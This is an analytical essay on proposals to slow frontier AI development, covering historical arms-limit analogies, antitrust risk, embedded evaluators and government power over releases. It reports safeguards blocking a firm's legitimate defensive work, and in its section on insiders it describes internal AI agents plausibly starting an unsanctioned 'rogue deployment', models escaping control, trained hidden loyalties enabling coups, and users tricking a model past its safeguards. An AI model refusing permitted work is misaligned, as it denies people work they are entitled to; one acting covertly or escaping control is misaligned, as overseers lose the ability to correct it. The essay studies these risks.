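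In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, American alliances and the cost of building a bomb probably all helped keep the number down. The treaty closed the list of recognised nuclear states, and nobody has joined the original five, but it didn't freeze the order among them. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in total warheads in the late 1970s, and China now has the third-largest arsenal. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, mostly because of the end of the Cold War and separate agreements between Washington and Moscow.

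Countries that stayed outside the treaty faced penalties, but these were not always permanent. After India's test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to tighten their rules. In 2008, 34 years after the test, the same group made an exception that let India buy civilian reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. India had then obtained most of what the treaty offered without accepting the lower rank.

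In the 1960s, China condemned the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an attempt by the two superpowers to keep a monopoly, even though the treaty's cut-off date put China among the five states it allowed to keep nuclear weapons. China joined in 1992. A government can evidently drop a principled objection once an agreement serves its interests, which supports the suggestion that Beijing's view of pacing AI development may change.

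The treaty's central exchange is almost the reverse of Amodei's plan. The nuclear powers offered technology to countries that accepted limits, whereas Amodei would withhold chips from China and still ask it to accept limits. A closer equivalent would offer China something it wants, such as some older chips, if it let inspectors see how it used them.

### American satellite export controls

The United States imposed the satellite controls on its own exporters. In the mid-1990s, two American satellite makers helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, and members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve China's missiles. Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the list of weapons covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). From March 1999, exporters needed a State Department licence to sell a satellite or its parts abroad,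 even to an ally.

Congress did not need consent from China or the European satellite makers for the controls. The controls prevented China from launching satellites with American parts, but they also burdened American manufacturers. Those manufacturers' foreign customers faced paperwork, delays and the risk of a refusal, while European companies could sell the same kind of product with fewer conditions.

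American companies' share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83% before 1999 to about 50% in the following years, by one widely quoted estimate. Industry figures based on revenue show a smaller drop, from a little over 60% to about 40%. The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, began to offer "ITAR-free" satellites built without restricted American parts. China launched one in 2005 and another in 2007. China also developed its own communications satellites and sold them to Nigeria and Venezuela.

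It is much less clear how much of the decline the controls caused. The late 1990s were an unusually good time for American manufacturers, because telephone companies such as Iridium were ordering whole fleets of satellites. Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, and demand fell further when the internet boom ended. Meanwhile, European companies were merging into stronger competitors. The market was also small enough for a few contracts to change the figures. If customers ordered 20 large satellites a year, a drop from 83% to 50% would mean fewer than seven orders. The ITAR-free satellites are the best evidence that the controls mattered, because customers chose them to avoid American licences.

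Doing without American parts was harder than the label suggested. Thales Alenia Space stopped using the label in 2013, after American officials investigated whether restricted components had gone into its satellites. By then, Congress had decided to relax the controls, and in 2014 most commercial satellites moved back to a less strict list, though the ban on exports to China remained.

ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* similarly argues that chip controls may speed up China's development of an independent industry and lead suppliers to reorganise so that future controls have less effect. These harms matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to transform the world. Washington began its broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, so China has already had four years to look for substitutes. It might find them during a year or two of pacing, since the first ITAR-free satellite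 launched six years after the rules changed.

### When limits preserved rank, and how AI differs

Limits preserved rank when they applied to something that others could count and that was hard to replace. Nobody could hide a battleship or build one quickly, and a country that gave up nuclear weapons had no equivalent. The weaker side also got something in return, such as safety from nearby bases or access to reactors. Rank changed when rivals could compete in ways the limit did not cover, as Japan did with cruisers, or when customers could buy elsewhere, as they did with satellites.

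By these standards, a limit on training compute would be a poor way to freeze the ranking of states. Officials can count chips fairly well, but developers can also improve a model through better algorithms, better data or more computation when it answers a question. If a treaty restricted only the size of training runs, companies would put more effort into these other methods, as navies did with cruisers. A threshold would also encourage developers to train models just below it.

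The choice of ratio would be a greater obstacle. On Parrack's estimate, China has about 11% as much AI compute as the United States. The ratio that offended Japan would give China 60% of the American level, and no American government would agree to that. Beijing would find it just as hard to sign a treaty that fixed today's ratio, because China expects to make more of its own chips. In 1921, Japan could accept a ratio near its actual strength because it expected to fall behind without a treaty. China would need to expect the same, or get some other benefit that made up for its lower rank.

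AI also differs from battleships in how much the follower learns from the leader. When the United States stopped building battleships, Japanese shipyards could still build them just as fast. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the current gap, if they could not learn from American ones. An American slowdown could therefore hold China back without any treaty. However, unlike a battleship, a model's weights can be copied, so a follower could also catch up overnight by stealing them.

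The length of an agreement also matters more for AI than it did for battleships. A battleship stayed in service for 20 years or more, so a ratio that lasted 14 years still described real fleets at the end. AI companies replace their best models within months, so even a one-year agreement could shape several generations of models. Governments would have to renegotiate far more often than the naval powers did, and would have less time to notice that the ranking had changed.

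Private companies own most frontier AI, whereas governments owned the battleships and bombs covered by earlier arms limits. A limit that left the United States ahead of China could still change which American company led, and those companies would help write the limit.

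## The case that the leading firms gain

Critics on the right and the left think pacing would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition. David Sacks made this charge on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In a post quoted by Townhall (2026), he wrote that the two companies have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and should stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He promised them goodwill if they slowed down on their own, but said that if they first demanded their preferred rules, he would take it as a bid for regulatory capture.

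Smaller developers have similar fears. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open models with backing from the United Arab Emirates. Bellamy estimated that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and he expects that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the best model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most compute, capital and distribution. Both men work for competitors of the leading companies, so they have an interest in the outcome too.

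Pacing could favour the leaders in three ways. Small companies might be unable to afford compliance, an agreement on speed might work like a cartel's limit on output, and open models might be unable to meet the safety requirements.

### Compliance costs

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, argues that only wealthy, established companies could comply with the rules Amodei wants. Anthropic's June framework gives some idea of the work involved. According to The Decoder, a covered developer would have to publish a safety framework, release a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator.

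The evaluator's fee could be the largest expense. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If a law required evaluation on that scale, the $200 million a year would be 0.5% of revenue for a company earning $40 billion, but 40% for one earning $500 million. A smaller developer with fewer models to check would presumably pay much less.

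Amodei replies that his rules would cover only frontier companies. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare young companies that are not at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would similarly base its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, adds that companies that only use other developers' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

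These exemptions may shrink over time. Anthropic wants to eventually replace its compute threshold with one based on capability, because developers will probably need less compute to build a dangerous model. If the revenue and spending test were also dropped, a small company could come under the rules by building a capable enough model. Compliance costs seem unlikely to stop anyone from founding an AI company, but they could make it harder for a mid-sized one to challenge Anthropic.

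President Trump has argued almost the opposite, asking on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can't both ruin the leading companies, as Trump suggests, and protect them, as Sacks argues.

### Why agreeing to slow down is legally risky

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so this prohibition doesn't apply to it.

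In an ordinary cartel, producers agree to sell less to raise the price. AI companies that agreed to slow development could still sell as much access to their existing models as they liked, but could spend less on training new ones. The American Conservative suspects that these savings are part of the attraction, because the race forces companies to spend so much that they lose money.

Suppose two companies each earn $30 billion a year after the cost of serving customers and spend all of it on training. If both cut that spending by a third, each makes a $10 billion profit. If only one makes the cut and 40% of its business moves to the other, it loses $2 billion while its rival makes $12 billion. Each company has a reason to keep spending unless it can count on the other to cut too.

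Companies that sincerely want more time for safety face the same difficulty. Lawfare cites a paper by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others that describes the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each company thinks it is better off not doing so. Sacks's advice to "go ahead" does little to solve this for a company acting alone. He also suggests that the two companies "agree not to build" superintelligence, but an agreement between two dominant companies to withhold a product could violate the Sherman Act.

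An antitrust specialist quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited a 1978 Supreme Court case as a reason to doubt that companies could defend a slowdown on safety grounds under existing law. In that case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

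Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to NPR, they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development and say the subscriptions they pay for will improve more slowly as a result. They will have to prove an agreement exists. Public statements in favour of slowing development are weak evidence of one, since competitors may hold the same opinion or ask for the same law.

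### Whether companies need an exemption

Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. Current and former officials are mostly sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety is already legal.

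Most of the specialists the Chamber of Commerce questioned also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the government to publish guidance. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) want safety talks to go ahead without an exemption, and in their subtitle they call the request for one "a ruse".

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for an antitrust exemption. It was written by people who advised the sponsors of a bill that would create one. It notes that government guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and that an official opinion on a proposed collaboration often takes months. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*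 (Felstead, 2025) also warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests.

The testimony shows that company lawyers are cautious, but sharing signs of an attack is very different from agreeing to delay new models. Kanter could be right that sharing such information is already legal while the legality of agreeing to a delay remains uncertain. Mondaq similarly notes that the government's 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of AI development.

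### What the Banks-Schiff bill would exempt

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026, would create two exemptions. One would let companies share information about certain AI security risks. The other would let them agree to delay or limit the development, training, release or use of AI if their only purpose was to reduce those risks.

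The risks include AI helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, AI escaping human control, and China or other hostile states stealing or distilling models. Self-improvement also counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the others. The bill could therefore cover much of what Amodei means by pacing, although *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage.

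Before slowing down together, companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they wanted to reduce and what they planned to restrict. They would not need its approval or have to set an end date, and the department would have to keep the notice from the public. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action had another purpose. They could lose the exemption because of an email about how much a delay would save on training.

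The bill's main weakness is that it tests why companies made an agreement but doesn't separately test how much the agreement harms competition. If the two companies in the example above cut training purely for safety, each would still be $10 billion better off, and the exemption would protect them. The sponsors' announcement, reprinted by Capitol Releases, promises to preserve existing protections against price-fixing and monopolisation, but the clause that names those offences applies only to sharing information. Companies that fixed prices under cover of a slowdown would still fail the purpose test, so the omission matters more for sincere delays that happen to weaken competition.

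An earlier version gave the government more power over such delays. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Bob Latta offered in June, required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could have asked a court to stop companies "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, the Justice Department could stop a sincere agreement only by showing that it would probably increase the overall security risk.

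Just Security considers it highly unlikely that companies could abuse the exemption. An expiry date for each agreement and a published summary of each notice would make abuse easier to detect without preventing a genuine safety delay.

### Rules that open models may be unable to meet

A rule can exclude open models without mentioning them. Anthropic's June framework would let a government agency withdraw a model that failed its tests, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. Safeguards create a similar problem, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the law required lasting safeguards for models above some level of capability, developers might have to keep their weights private to comply.

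The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting makers of new drugs design an approval process so expensive that generics never reach the market. A Townhall column by Erick Erickson names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose and puts its open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Erickson says that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost all of the column, so the estimate needs a better source. If it is roughly right, though, a threshold set at today's frontier would affect open models within months.

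Restricting open models could also make some defenders less secure. The American Conservative points out that Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, to analyse the July attack because the safeguards on Claude models blocked its requests. But attackers also benefit from models without safeguards. Restricting very capable open models could therefore be justified even though it would help Anthropic by leaving fewer cheap alternatives to its models.

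### Who should decide the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him to design the rules. He argues that each part of the plan benefits Anthropic, partly because the company wants the government to make its rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already uses. He also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they get in its way. Karpf would rather have the government hold AI companies liable for harm, and he cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's argument that the FTC could already enforce the law more aggressively.

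Karpf overstates his case when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI. But until such a law exists, Anthropic decides how to interpret its own promises. A binding law would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would slow down to obey the law rather than to keep an agreement with competitors.

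Sacks objects that an approval process would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products. Amodei's November principles would leave companies open to lawsuits even if they complied with the new rules, though a company could still cite its approval in court as evidence that it had been careful. Sacks also thinks that the threat of lawsuits and lost customers already gives AI companies good reasons to be safe. That is plausible for ordinary accidents but less convincing for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

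### The gains to companies just behind the leaders

If a limit applies only to the leading companies, their nearest competitors should benefit most. Just Security warns that a company may lose ground to others if it spends longer on safety, and the same could happen to a group of companies that slowed down together. If the leaders worked at half speed for a year, Bellamy's institute could close its 6-month gap with them, or halve it if half of the institute's progress depended on theirs.

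Bellamy predicts the opposite because he is considering a freeze that binds everyone. His institute would then be left selling a weaker model that it could not improve. Under a capability threshold, by contrast, followers could catch up, and more companies would be near the frontier with less to distinguish their models. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose part of their lead, which is a good reply to the charge that they designed pacing to protect it. But the same reasoning casts doubt on Amodei's claim that developers could keep their commercial advantage.

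A cartel would have the same problem with competitors outside it. If only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, customers could move to Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, so the agreement would hold only if these companies joined it or a law bound them too. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan to proposals that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, made during the Great Depression. Swope wanted government-backed trade associations to keep prices high, and his ideas influenced the National Recovery Administration. A law can hold a cartel together by binding companies that would otherwise undercut it. But Amodei's plan does not set prices, and his thresholds would leave companies below the frontier free to compete.

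Followers that catch up in capability may still fail to win customers. A cap on research compute would free many of the leaders' chips, which they could use to serve more customers at lower prices. A follower with an equally good model but much less compute might struggle to do the same.

### The gains to businesses that use AI

Businesses that use AI could also benefit from a slowdown, because many have not yet made good use of the models they already have. The National cites a Stanford report in which 88% of the organisations surveyed used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, but the share using AI agents was below 10% in almost every area. The Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis found that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours by August that year. Companies still had to connect models to their own data, redesign jobs around them and teach staff when to rely on them,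 much as factories needed time to reorganise around electric motors.

The National also cites a randomised experiment by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The experiment tested tools from early 2025 on software the programmers knew very well, so it is poor evidence about current models. The adoption figures are more relevant, though they are old for a fast-moving technology.

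A slowdown would help businesses held back mainly by their own organisation and hurt those that can't automate a task because existing models make too many mistakes. Better models might even make adoption easier, for example by connecting themselves to a company's old software. Slow adopters are most likely to gain, because they would have time to catch up with competitors that would otherwise have moved on to the next model.

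### Predictions for entry, prices and market share

These accounts make different predictions about what would happen if American developers slowed down:

| What happens under pacing | Entry | Prices | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs protect the leaders | Fewer companies grow beyond the legal thresholds | Slightly higher than without the rules | Shifts from mid-sized developers to the largest |
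| An agreement on speed works like a cartel | Profits attract new developers unless the law binds them too | Fall more slowly than before for the same quality | Barely changes among the leaders |
| Safety rules exclude open models | Fewer new open models appear near the frontier | Rise for customers who relied on cheap open models | Shifts from open to closed models |
| Companies just behind the leaders catch up | More companies reach the frontier | Fall faster as models become more alike | Shifts from the leaders to their followers |
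| Businesses use the time to adopt AI | More companies build products on existing models | No clear change | Slow adopters win back customers in their own industries |

A test of prices has to compare models of the same quality before and after a slowdown, because competition and better technology can make AI cheaper even while a cartel keeps prices higher than they would otherwise be. Stable market shares would not prove a cartel existed, since customers may be reluctant to switch. The evidence would be stronger if all the leading companies cut training spending at once while their profits rose and they lost no customers to outsiders.

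The effects of compliance costs should be easiest to see near the thresholds. If Anthropic's June framework became law, developers might keep their AI revenue just below the $500 million threshold or sell themselves to larger companies as they approached it. Either would support the charge that the rules protect the leaders. If companies instead grew past the threshold at the same rate as before, compliance costs would probably not be a serious barrier.

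## The case that insiders, evaluators and governments gain

Market shares cover only the models that companies sell. Developers often keep their most capable models to themselves for a time, and a slowdown could lengthen that time. The people who can use those models, inspect them or decide when to release them may then gain power, whichever company or country is ahead.

### Developers and their unreleased models

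A developer's staff always get a new model before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its employees had access to the model about seven months before the public.

The gap depends on how long the company waits and how fast it works in the meantime. If it holds every model back for 6 months, the public is 6 months of progress behind its staff. If research then doubles in speed, the same wait puts the public 12 months behind, measured at the old pace. A limit that halved the original research speed would shrink the gap to 3 months, with the same wait. Insiders therefore gain most from a restriction that delays release but leaves internal use alone.

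*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described how such a gap could keep widening. A company uses its best model to automate research, develops the next model sooner, then uses that one the same way. Because it sells none of these models, outsiders may not notice how far ahead it is. Apollo feared that the models might escape human control unobserved, or that the company might gain enough economic power to escape its government's control. It recommended written rules on who may use internal models and for what, a board to oversee that use, and reports to selected officials.

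There is now some evidence for the first fear. METR reviewed models that companies were using in early 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. "Minimal" is an important qualification, but tests done just before a release would come too late to prevent even a minimal rogue deployment.

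*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines the second fear. Anyone who seizes power today needs many soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

The authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI developer might train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later adopts. Or a small group might have exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. A long release delay makes the third more likely. The first two could happen at any speed of development, although a slower pace would give auditors more time to look for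 hidden loyalties.

All three require AI well beyond what companies have shown in public, and a coup by force would also require weapons or control over the people who hold them. The report is better read as a warning than as a forecast. Its safeguards would be fairly easy to put in place. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, even if their own executives asked, and would log internal use in a way no executive could disable. They would also share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies so that no single group had sole access.

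Current rules and proposals include only part of this. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's emergency agency a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Amodei's November principles would require a risk assessment when a company starts using a frontier model internally. thezvi doubts that such reports are hard to game, and accuses Anthropic of writing one framework to satisfy SB 53 while actually following another. Amodei's waiting period would interrupt the loop Apollo described. But staff could still use a new model for other purposes, such as a cyberattack or a political campaign, so the waiting period would not replace rules on who may use it and for what.

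### Customers who receive restricted models

Developers sometimes let a few outsiders use a model they consider too dangerous for the public. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says Mythos can break into computer networks on its own, faster and more reliably than most human specialists.

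Anthropic gave the model to companies and nonprofits through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The partners were to use the model for defensive security work and share what they learned.

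OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

These organisations mainly gained time. Suppose a bank receives a model in April and uses it to find 100 serious flaws in its systems, and criminals get a comparable model in July. The bank has three months to repair the flaws, while a competitor without access has to start repairs when the attacks begin. Security companies could also build products around the model before their rivals.

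Some of the benefit reached everyone else. If the Linux Foundation's developers repair a flaw in Linux, anyone who installs the update is safer, whereas a repair to a bank's private software protects only that bank and its customers. The partners include Google and Microsoft, which both sell rival models, so the list gives little support to the idea that Anthropic chose partners to weaken its competitors. However, Google and Amazon are major investors in Anthropic, and OpenAI was not a launch partner.

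Organisations without special access can end up worse off than before the restrictions, as Hugging Face did when Claude's safeguards hindered its response to the July attack. A hospital or a small country's government would probably be even less likely to get onto a list that a company draws up privately. Those on the list may hesitate to criticise the company that can remove them.

A company could limit this advantage by publishing its criteria for access, the names of recipients and a date for reconsidering the restrictions. A right of appeal would help organisations that it turned down. Neither Amodei's five principles nor the four measures in the White House accord address who should receive a restricted model. The best protection at present is that Anthropic and OpenAI run competing programmes, so an applicant rejected by one can try the other.

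### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators have less commercial use for a model than these customers do, but they can learn much more about how a company built it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal tools at Anthropic. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

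The six METR evaluators at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when an assessment really needs them. The evaluators also work separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic can't see what they are doing.

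Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the hidden text. Other evaluators have weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Example |
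|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions and that it reserved the right to approve what evaluators published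 if it had not worked with them before. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

METR therefore gains knowledge and a public voice, but no power to stop a training run. Its public statements could still hurt a company. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report that one of them could not control its models might frighten investors. METR has also had inside access to four competing companies, so it may know better than any of them which is ahead.

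The companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. Such a ban would protect trade secrets but would also prevent an evaluator from noticing that one company's safeguards were much worse than another's. An evaluator with only one host would also have more to lose if that host ended the arrangement.

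Evaluators become targets for thieves as well. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The more a small nonprofit knows about several companies' unreleased models, the more a foreign intelligence service would gain by breaking in.

### Whether METR is independent enough

The American Conservative raised the question of family ties. It reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation, has helped fund METR. It also reports that the foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy did support the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The foundation is not on the list of supporters METR publishes today, but that list is incomplete.

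METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. It does make heavy use of free access to the companies' models. Its named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. With that much money from other sources, METR is unlikely to soften a report because it needs Anthropic's money.

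METR's professional ties are harder to dismiss. El Destape's Argentine report *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* says that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work there, and that Sacks has criticised METR's links to people and investors around Anthropic. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Writing as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, she explained that METR has to compete with the laboratories for staff because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details that only specialists understand.

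Karpf expects a revolving door between evaluators and AI companies. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. METR's $71 million would cover about 178 annual salaries of $400,000, so it can probably match that pay for a small team, but not the eight-figure offers that Karpf says the most sought-after engineers receive. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it would help, but it would also make evaluation a less attractive career.

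The need for continued access may influence METR more than money does. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data. They stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually received, but they said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier review of four companies, says that any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. METR agreed to remove some interesting supporting details from that report and did not always mark the removal.

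Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The October terms addressed the concern about a veto but not this objection. Bank supervisors, to whom Anthropic compares its evaluators, have the legal authority to stay in a bank without its consent.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. A small team may still find important problems. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and discovered several new weaknesses. Six people working on nothing else could do about 96 such exercises in a 48-week year, which is enough to expose particular failures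 but not to certify that a whole company is safe.

### What Anthropic is paying Accenture

Anthropic and Accenture "each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity in ..." over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's press release described the money more loosely, as an investment in AI safety. Because the $1 billion is each company's planned spending, the announcements do not support The American Conservative's use of that figure for Anthropic's payments to Accenture, and dividing it by five does not give the annual price of an evaluation.

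Anthropic pays Accenture for embedded evaluation, at a price it has not published. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic is funding the work directly for now but would prefer government or pooled funding in the long run. The two companies already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025, to sell AI services. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By this standard, Accenture has a much clearer conflict of interest than METR.

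Using several evaluators would keep any one of them from becoming too powerful or too dependent. Anthropic has begun to do this, and its agreement with Accenture lets both companies work with others. But a company that chooses its own evaluators can give the best access to the friendliest. A regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all frontier companies. Amodei's principles would make embedded evaluators compulsory, and Anthropic's June framework supports public or pooled funding, so together they cover most of this proposal.

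### Governments with the power to block a model

Official evaluators had very little power when they started. In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that users could trick the model into giving answers its safeguards should have prevented. As FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* explained, the American institute tested models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company had to follow its advice.

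Europe has gone further. Founders Pledge identified the EU AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, starting on 2 August 2026. The AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the office, tell developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion. These powers mainly cover models offered in Europe, so the EU has less control over models that an American company uses only internally.

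A government that can block a model can also threaten to do so to win other concessions. American officials have already put heavy pressure on a developer without having that power. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. The company objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

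The government had a legitimate interest in the terms on which its suppliers work, and it could have bought from someone other than Anthropic. It went further by declaring Anthropic a risk, which threatened the company's business with other military contractors. If officials had also controlled the release of Anthropic's next model, they could have threatened its business with all its customers.

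An agency could favor one company without refusing permission to another. Suppose two companies submit equally safe models on 1 March. The agency approves one on 1 April and keeps asking the other for more information until 1 July. The first company gets a three-month head start, which is about the usual gap between leading American developers. The agency might have had good technical questions, or it might have been punishing the second company for refusing to weaken its safeguards for the military. Outsiders could not tell which unless the agency had to publish its reasons.

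Companies can usually ask American courts to overturn an arbitrary decision by a federal agency, but if a case takes a year, the model may be obsolete by the time the company wins. Merger law offers a better arrangement. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and normally wait 30 days, which officials can extend by asking for more information. An agency that wants to block the merger then generally has to persuade a court. A similar rule for AI would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it would also allow the release of a dangerous model if the agency had too few staff to finish its tests in time. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a judge extend the deadline.

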